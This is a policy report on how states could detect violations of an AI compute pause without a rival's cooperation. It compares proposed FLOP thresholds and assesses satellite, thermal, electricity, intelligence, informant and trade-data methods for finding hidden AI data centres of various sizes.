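# Detecting violations of an AI compute pause when rival states do not cooperate

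## What is a compute pause, and when would it have to rely on detection?

A compute pause is a halt to AI training above an agreed or declared amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Its advocates want to stop the development of more powerful general-purpose AI for years, possibly decades, while people keep using existing systems. Most designs need governments to cooperate by declaring their chips, letting inspectors into data centres and allowing others to track new chips from the factory to where they run. The United States and China lead frontier AI development and do not trust each other. If one of them refused inspectors or later expelled them, the other would have to rely on its own satellites, intelligence services and trade data, and on whatever pressure it could apply after finding a violation.

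### Why limit training through chips

Training a model means running a very large number of arithmetic operations over data and adjusting the model's internal values along the way. One such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a whole training run measures the run's size. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips working together, is a different quantity: FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ, analysts express a cluster's power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia) that would match it. Size and speed together give the length of a run:

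time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed the cluster achieves)

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a cluster of 10,000 H100s achieves half its nominal speed, it passes 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and needs more than six years to reach 10^27.

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", defends using it on practical grounds. It argues that officials can measure compute and act on the result before anyone has trained the model, whereas tests of finished models miss dangers that no tester has thought of.

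Chips are also far easier to track than code, which anyone can copy. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This is the basis for the verification plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), shows that the chips depend on a few companies: TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

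A fixed FLOP limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take less than 4 × 10^23 in three years, a 27-fold reduction. Progress can also jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit as models reach the same test scores with less compute. Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to check from abroad than a data center.

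### Where the line would run

Four proposals set numerical thresholds for the prohibition, and these differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The proposals are the MIRI draft, the "Pause Button" paper, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the figures. In the table, "post-training" means further training of an existing model.

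| Proposal | Ban above | Monitoring or licence above | Hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues ("Pause Button") | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

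In the "Pause Button" paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a strict ban, which is stronger than that wording. However, Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter reading presumably reflects what the first one meant.

These are very different pauses. Developers passed the MIRI threshold some time ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download either model. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The hardware bans in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal correspond to clusters of very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively.

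The choice of compute threshold strongly affects how well a state can detect violations by itself. Every detection method becomes unreliable below some facility size. A low threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, is safer if everyone complies, but it is harder to police from outside. A violator needs fewer chips or less time to exceed it, so outsiders must find a smaller facility or find it sooner.

### A pause with full cooperation

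Scher and colleagues describe a pause in which the main rivals take part. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form the first Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. The coalition would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The next step in enforcing a pause is to find the chips that already exist. Owners must report what they hold. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies check those reports against supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers' accounts, and they can call for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary submission would be enough, since each of the two powers will assume the other is hiding chips.

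Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its nominal speed, it would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for banned runs, but only two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitored runs. The exemption for small clusters is therefore unlikely to allow a banned run, but it could allow runs that should be monitored to escape monitoring.

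Inspectors have continuous physical access to the facilities. Their first job is to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), because the agreement is meant to leave existing applications alone. They also check that developers use only approved methods in the mid-sized training runs that the coalition permits. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator powers the chips down and inspectors keep verifying that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections.

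Monitors track new chips as they leave the factories so that none end up in unmonitored buildings, and export controls keep chips and chip-making equipment away from countries outside the agreement. Separate rules restrict research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for interviews and intelligence work to be of some use.

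They concede that the political will for all this does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

### Prevention and detection

Nearly every measure in that design is preventive, meaning that it makes a forbidden training run impossible or very hard. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they want dangerous development to be technically and logistically infeasible as well as illegal, and they draw a comparison with tax. A FLOP cap built into the hardware resembles an employer withholding payroll tax, which leaves the worker little to evade. Seizing illicit chips is more like collecting unpaid tax, because the tax office must first discover that somebody underpaid.

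Detection-based enforcement relies only on finding violations and responding to them. The state enforcing the pause counts on the fear of discovery to deter cheating. This can work only if it detects a violation early enough for its response to keep the violator from benefiting. How early that must be depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to violate the pause. Proof that arrives after a rival has finished training may justify a protest or a sanction, but the rival will still have the model.

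Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting existing chips keep running preserves useful applications but also keeps breakout time short. They think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the supply chain were decommissioned instead. Their plan relies on strong verification to compensate for the short breakout time. Without inspectors, breakout time would be just as short, and there would be much less warning of a violation.

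They also note that methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, such as a government announcing its departure and starting training. The draft's tools against an overt violation are export controls, diplomacy, sanctions and, at the most extreme, unspecified means of disruption.

### Three tasks, and what survives a refusal

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden capacity, meaning AI chips or facilities that the monitoring side does not know about. They considered only technical feasibility, leaving aside sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other. Their scheme is still useful when rival states do not cooperate, because it shows what each task needs and therefore what the monitoring side loses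 if a state refuses.

Preventing misuse of monitored chips requires access to the building for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to check that the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the task solvable, since in the worst case the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. If a state refuses access, almost none of this is possible. Chips that a rival bought abroad might carry built-in controls, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to update the firmware. An outside analyst may know where a data centre is but not whether its operators are training a new model or serving an old one. A refusal therefore means that violations could go undetected at known sites as well as hidden ones.

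Some control over new chips survives without the rival's cooperation. With full cooperation, monitors would trace each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation, and authorities would halt any factory where monitors could not do this. Without it, the countries that host the bottlenecks in chip production can still refuse to sell, but they cannot track chips that leak through the controls or that the rival makes itself. Domestic production is becoming more important. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was developing competitors, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A state outside the monitoring regime could run its factories in the open and keep foreign monitors out. Koopmanschap and Barten are reassured that nobody can yet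 build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, but such a state would not need one.

A state's refusal to cooperate hampers the search for hidden capacity less than the other two tasks, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, this search is also the first to become intractable as the threshold falls. Satellite surveillance needs no consent, though aircraft need access to the airspace and getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility. In a working agreement, declarations reveal most existing chips, and if the tracking of new chips holds, monitors need to search for hidden stock only once, when a country joins. Without declarations and tracking, they have more to look for and can never stop looking. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, though they expect that this may change as governments grasp the stakes.

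### Four levels of cooperation

Under a treaty that allows inspections, detection supplements them. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, and a challenge inspection can confirm or rule out what they suspect, so false alarms are tolerable. The MIRI draft is a treaty of this kind, and it explicitly supports independent verification by both the United States and China.

A treaty without inspections would still have common rules, including a FLOP threshold, a shared definition of a violation and perhaps a list of declared facilities. Each party would check the others through national technical means, which are a state's own ways of monitoring another state without its permission. In arms-control treaties the term chiefly meant satellites and remote sensors, but writers on AI often extend it to espionage and open-source research. A state using these methods can mostly establish discrepancies,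 such as a large data centre missing from the list or chip purchases well beyond the declared stock. It usually cannot determine how many FLOP a particular run used. Negotiators who expect to do without inspectors would probably be wiser to limit what is visible from outside, such as the number and size of facilities, and to treat the FLOP threshold more as the purpose of the rule than as the test of compliance.

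Under parallel unilateral pledges, each government announces its own halt in its own words and can withdraw it. There is no common text, so analysts have to compare a rival's conduct with the rival's own announcement. If they find a new cluster, the rival can reply that the cluster runs only inference, or that its training stays below the limit the rival had in mind, and the observing government has no agreed definition with which to contradict it. That government has to decide for itself whether the evidence justifies ending its own pause.

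After a treaty collapses, observers at first know more than they would if states had only made pledges, because analysts can start from the inspectors' last inventory of chips and sites. That inventory becomes outdated as owners move hardware and factories produce more. If the departing state has declared its intentions, the violation is already known, and analysts need to estimate how fast the state is moving and whether there is still time to respond. If the state formally stays in the treaty but shuts inspectors out, the expulsion is a warning, though it does not establish whether the state is training a model.

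### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In late 2026 the two governments are still some way short of the weakest of these arrangements. Neither has pledged a pause, but they have begun discussing AI risks as part of their trade negotiations. Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reported that China's Commerce Ministry had confirmed a first dialogue on AI on 24 September. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, each side published a short passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The passages announce a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but neither mentions verification. The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

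Bessent, who leads for the American side, said on 10 November that his expectations included sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and having a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

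The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue promised in the September texts. The two sides chose 27 November for that dialogue and again prepared for it through the trade channel, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Whether the session took place is unconfirmed. No limit on training exists yet, and nothing in the two governments' announcements or in Bessent's remarks suggests that verifying such limits was on the agenda.

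Even the incident channel would require more cooperation than it may seem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

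Meanwhile, the United States has continued to use chip controls, which do not require China's consent. Mint reported that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the administration moved to tighten scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

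## What can a state observe in a rival's territory without permission?

Some surveillance, like export controls, works without the target's consent. How much a government can learn this way depends mostly on whether the sensor or informant has to be somewhere the rival controls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. This list overstates what a state can observe without permission, because an electricity meter belongs to a utility that answers to the rival's government, and a whistleblower needs a safe way to reach somebody abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted physical detection methods by the access each one needs, and the table does the same for a wider range of methods.

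| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Optical and thermal satellites | Nothing from the rival |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to enter the airspace, or a covert flight |
| Electricity records | The utility's cooperation, or espionage |
| Signals and cyber intelligence | No permission, but a signal to intercept or a way into a network |
| Geophysical sensors | Equipment close to the suspected site |
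| Spies, defectors and informants | No permission, but a person who knows something and will talk |
| Formal whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | The rival's cooperation, if they are to work well |
| Customs and financial records | Nothing from the rival if the records are at home or with allies; otherwise espionage |

### Following the heat from 10,000 chips

An AI facility is visible because it draws so much power. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, at about 10 MW. That figure is rather low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses Nvidia's server specifications to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW for 10,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, also counts the switches that connect the servers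 and the building's lighting, cooling and electrical losses. Its *Methodology* adds 14% for the extra computing equipment and a further 20 to 40% for the building at peak, which would raise the 13 MW to a site maximum of between 18 and 21 MW.

Newer chips need less power to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart use a 1.6-fold annual improvement in performance per watt. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would do the work of this cluster on about 4 MW, so the physical signs of a given amount of compute get weaker over time.

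Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat as fast as they draw it. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and a water loop or a refrigerant takes it to equipment that releases it outdoors. A cooling tower releases it by evaporating water, while an air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow outside air across a coil. The operator cannot postpone releasing the heat, because a building that draws 10 MW and sheds less than that soon becomes too hot for the chips.

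Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the facility fits on about 2,000 square metres. It would give off 5 kW of heat per square metre, around five times the power of direct midday sunlight and far more than an ordinary office or warehouse of the same size. They add that cooling towers and large water-cooled plant make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the American survey data they cite, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower beside a small building is therefore a good reason to examine the site more closely.

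The cooling equipment can be compact, though. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. One tower of that size could serve the example facility using a third of its capacity, so an analyst may be looking for only one or two units.

### What optical satellites show

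Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images show whatever stands outdoors. At an AI data centre this usually means cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a grid substation. Epoch AI's analysts look for all three together, since warehouses and factories of similar size rarely have them all. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained image analyst, puts the resolution needed to identify these features at 50 centimetres per pixel. Identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are enough to follow land clearing and the outlines of new buildings.

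Several other kinds of building resemble data centres. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have air-cooled chillers, and a very large flat-roofed hall may be a warehouse, especially if it has trucks and loading bays along its sides. It is hardest to tell AI data centres from other data centres. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can do this, and they cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI. Designs also vary by country and company. Chinese operators often enclose the substation in a plain rectangular building, though the cables still come out of it. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium AI chips.

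Sources disagree about whether satellites can find unknown data centres, but for now they are better at confirming suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, based on results from an automated image classifier. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic, and it regards automated search as mostly conceptual so far. Epoch AI's experience supports the Federation's view. Its analysts found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning satellite images, but only after news reports had named the county, and they had pictures of an Amazon site in Indiana for comparison. A classifier that recognises known data centres may still produce too many false alarms when applied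 to a whole country.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tried the method on two publicly known sites. One was a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its analyst compared Khazna's announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, many of them free.

Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, the company might have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025,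 then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

Because the analyst already knew where to look, this tested monitoring rather than discovery. The site was also ten times the size of the example facility. The earliest image, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies the place as a future data centre. The result is still encouraging for a pause that restricts new construction. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a state that watches a known site should see an expansion many months before the rival can run anything in it. The watching state gets no such warning about existing buildings.

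An analyst used images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a stated capacity of 200,000 GPUs, to test how much can be learned about a finished facility. The images show three substations. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image giving the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. This agrees with the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

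The clearest finding concerned the site's gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The company removed turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Outsiders were therefore able to count equipment, compare the count with a legal limit and detect an excess. But the aerial photographs were taken from an aeroplane, which a rival could keep out of its airspace, although the Federation argues that purchased satellite images would have worked as well. The legal limit and the substation capacities came from public documents, which may not be available to an analyst studying a secretive state, even one who has images of the site.

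### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has turned the cooling estimate into a repeatable calculation. From the specifications of hundreds of products, it worked out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. The analysts then count the units in an image:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws, and the overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Dividing the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, gives the number of chips.

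Cooling units that look the same can differ from the model's prediction by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs them. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that value, and further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites. The estimates also depend on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

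Estimating chips from power would be even less reliable at a secret site. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a data centre uses, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the opening date. An intelligence agency looking at an unexplained building may not know who owns it. Images from construction can help, because the floor layout sometimes shows where the racks will stand, but only if they were taken before the roof went on.

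### Thermal infrared

Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, day and night. Most buildings warm and cool with the weather and their occupants' working hours, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a running data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day because its chips and cooling run continuously. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites because so much heat is hard to mask.

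There is little evidence so far that thermal satellite imagery can identify data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists lists it as a subject for future research. The Federation points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers roughly 160 pixels, but most of the heat leaves through the cooling equipment, and a cooling tower covers only a handful of pixels. Evaporative towers release much of the heat as water vapour, which warms the surrounding surfaces little. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run hot day and night, so constant heat alone does not identify a data centre. Clouds block thermal images as they do optical ones.

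Thermal images may be more useful for checking on sites that analysts have already found. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to establish when a data centre starts operating, which is often unclear from ordinary photographs. Drones need access to the airspace, but a satellite with fine enough resolution could do the same job over a country that refuses it.

### Electricity

An AI facility draws a large load that varies little between day and night. In a utility's records, a 10 MW load of this kind can be distinguished from shops and offices, but not from crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills or large hospital campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and that the largest mine reaches 500 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is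 probably too low because it misses facilities in China.

A state can do some energy monitoring without the utility's help. It can photograph power lines and substations from orbit and study published statistics, as economists have done when they compared China's energy use with its reported growth. But the utility holds the data on hourly consumption at a particular address, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a government without permission would have to obtain grid data through espionage. A site that generates its own power leaves no record at the utility, though gas turbines may be visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

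With good records, an analyst can use energy consumption to estimate a rough ceiling on compute. If the example cluster runs at half its nominal speed, it uses about 560 MWh to complete 10^24 FLOP. Over 30 days it uses 7,200 MWh and performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling depends on how efficient the chips are and how well the operator uses them. Most importantly, it includes every operation the chips performed, whatever the purpose.

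### Signals, cyber intelligence and geophysical sensing

During a large training run, the chips exchange huge amounts of data as they update the model together. This traffic would be strong evidence of training, but it stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't intercept it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular, such as a download of training data or an upload of a saved model. Many other businesses produce similar traffic, and a cluster with no external connection produces none.

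Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies would intercept the communications of AI developers, data centres and chip producers. Orders, schedules and complaints about delays could reveal a project that no satellite has found. Breaking into a developer's computers could also show which model the developer is training and on how many chips, which hardly any other remote method could show directly. Public sources give no basis for estimating how often such break-ins would succeed against a well-defended state project. An agency that publishes intercepted files may lose its access, and third countries have little means of checking its claims.

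Geophysical sensors can detect the slight ground vibration and sound from a data centre's compressors and fans, and the electromagnetic emissions from its electrical equipment. These signals weaken quickly with distance, so the sensors have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the method as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. It is most useful for underground facilities, which optical satellites cannot photograph once construction is over. However, Scher and Thiergart note that evidence of digging does not by itself distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. In a hostile country, someone would first have to place the sensors secretly.

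### People who know

A state can also learn about a training project from the people who work on it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers named for three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' employees who could also notice something wrong. An engineer may know what the chips are doing and whether the managers think it is legal, neither of which a photograph can show.

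Some ways of getting information from a rival's employees require the rival's permission. The programme Baker and colleagues favour includes confidential channels, rewards and regular face-to-face contact between employees and foreign verifiers. The face-to-face contact would need the rival government's agreement, as would formal interviews. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a unilateral method, but they acknowledge that a determined government might block its employees from making contact, and they mention regular interviews as a remedy. If the rival refuses interviews, the remaining human sources are recruited agents, defectors, people who travel or emigrate, and employees who disclose information by accident.

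Money can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator's programme, under which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after their information about Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement. This example overstates how well rewards would work against a rival state, because those informants were legally protected in the country where they reported, whereas somebody who exposes a secret state project might face prison for espionage. A government can also lower the risk of a leak by telling few people about the project and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research may reduce the number of people who need to know, although managers and construction workers probably still would.

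Informants can be mistaken, or they can lie for money or on behalf of a government, so analysts look for a second source before trusting them. Satellite images can provide one. An informant can name a building that analysts would not have picked out from images alone, and the images can then show whether its power and cooling match the informant's account. Baker and colleagues add that an effort to defeat one detection method can create openings for another. A site that avoids the usual outward signs costs more to build and involves more people who know it is unusual.

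### Purchases and imports

The example facility costs enough to leave a financial trail. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million. Epoch AI's cost model estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $380 million for a complete 10 MW installation. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-centre components. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing imports with the known needs of declared facilities and treating a large unexplained surge as a sign of a violation.

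Exporters, banks and shipping companies outside the rival's territory hold many of these records, so the monitoring state and its allies can demand them under their own laws. American practice offers some precedent. American banks must already report suspicious transactions, and one such report in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to more than $100 million in seized proceeds. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the buyers and users of exported military equipment before and after shipment, but officials need permission to inspect the equipment on the buyer's premises.

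Cloud companies, universities and banks buy the same hardware for permitted purposes, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of a violation. It also does not show where the chips ended up. Trade data increasingly miss chips in China, because chips made and sold domestically do not pass through customs. These data are better for estimating how many chips a rival might have than for finding the building that holds them.

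### Epoch's catalogue and the 15% figure

Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres is the largest public attempt to combine these sources. Its researchers start from company announcements, news, databases and social media posts. They then look for permits and buy satellite images, which they use to estimate each site's power, chips and cost. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner and, as a rule of thumb, lie within 10 kilometres of one another.

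Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalogue covered 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI's announcement from late 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, gives the same percentage but a smaller total, with 13 large American sites holding about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The larger total presumably comes from a later count.

The 15% figure reflects how much Epoch AI had catalogued at the time, not the limit of what outside observers can find. Epoch AI began with large sites that it could trace through public sources, most of them in the United States, and did not attempt a worldwide search. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at an estimated 44% across 86 sites by 16 September 2026, and at 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage roughly tripled in a year because Epoch AI worked through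 more sites, not because satellites became three times better.

The 46% figure is not a detection rate. To measure one, someone would have to ask searchers to find a set of facilities without telling them the locations, then count how many they found and how many other buildings they wrongly flagged. The catalogue does not provide such a test, and few of the operators it lists were trying to hide. Companies advertise their largest data centres to investors, and American local authorities publish permits that can include blueprints. A secret military cluster would have no such publicity or public permits. However, Epoch AI has no spies and cannot intercept communications, so an intelligence agency might find more than Epoch AI has.

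The catalogue shows that distance and secrecy do not completely prevent observation. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, and estimated the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. An estimate like this could help a foreign government decide whether a known Chinese site is large enough to matter, but it gives little indication of how many sites remain unknown.

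### What the outside of a building cannot reveal

Even if a government learns the location, power and approximate chip count of the example facility, it still does not know whether the facility breaks the rules, because training and inference can use the same chips, substation and cooling towers. Satellite images cannot show how fast the fans are turning. For many American sites, where information is plentiful, Epoch AI does not know which AI company is renting the chips.

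Forbidden runs are also hard to detect because they can be short. Under the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the example cluster could complete a prohibited run in less than 8% of a month and serve customers for the rest. Its monthly electricity bill and outward appearance might be almost the same as if it had served customers all month. The limit also applies to a whole run, which a developer can divide among several sites, so the activity at one building may not show whether the run exceeded it.

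Baker and colleagues think finer measurements of power draw might broadly distinguish training from deployment but would be too coarse to verify a rule against particular kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart expect even this broad distinction to be difficult to make when a state is trying to obscure it. The measurements they have in mind would come from sensors at the data centre, which the rival has refused to allow.

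Baker and colleagues suggest that public sources could reveal a forbidden model through its economic, scientific or military effects. These effects would appear only after the model had been built, and they might not be visible for some time if a government kept the model for internal use.

A rule about what is visible from outside, such as a limit on the size of facilities, avoids most of these problems. So does an order to switch a site off, because a data centre without power cannot train anything. Scher and Thiergart think power measurements, or possibly thermal images, could confirm that a site is off. However, switching a site off also stops its permitted AI services.

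## How large must a hidden facility be before outsiders can find it?

A limit on facility size works only if the watching state can find facilities that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size below which each detection method stops being reliable, by asking what would reveal an AI facility of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100-equivalents. They conclude that sites of about 10,000 are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

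### From a campus to a shipping container

A facility with fewer chips draws proportionally less power, but its cooling equipment, the main clue in a satellite image, is of a different type. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, except that the building in the top row is the 100 MW site at Ajman.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Building | How common the cooling is |
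|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large arrays | 20 halls | Rare |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | About 2,000 m² | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Small or mid-sized commercial building | Central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings and 19% of the floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

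A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is conspicuous in almost every way. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines, so even the grid connection should be visible in satellite images. A site of 10,000 can still be identified by its cooling towers, which stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the small rooftop units on some offices.

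At 1,000 H100-equivalents, there are no cooling towers to spot, because manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW data centres use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes on a concrete pad or a roof, and many ordinary buildings have them too. An aircraft could photograph them from the side and in much finer detail, which might help a little. At 100 H100-equivalents, no photograph of the exterior would help, because the outdoor equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning.

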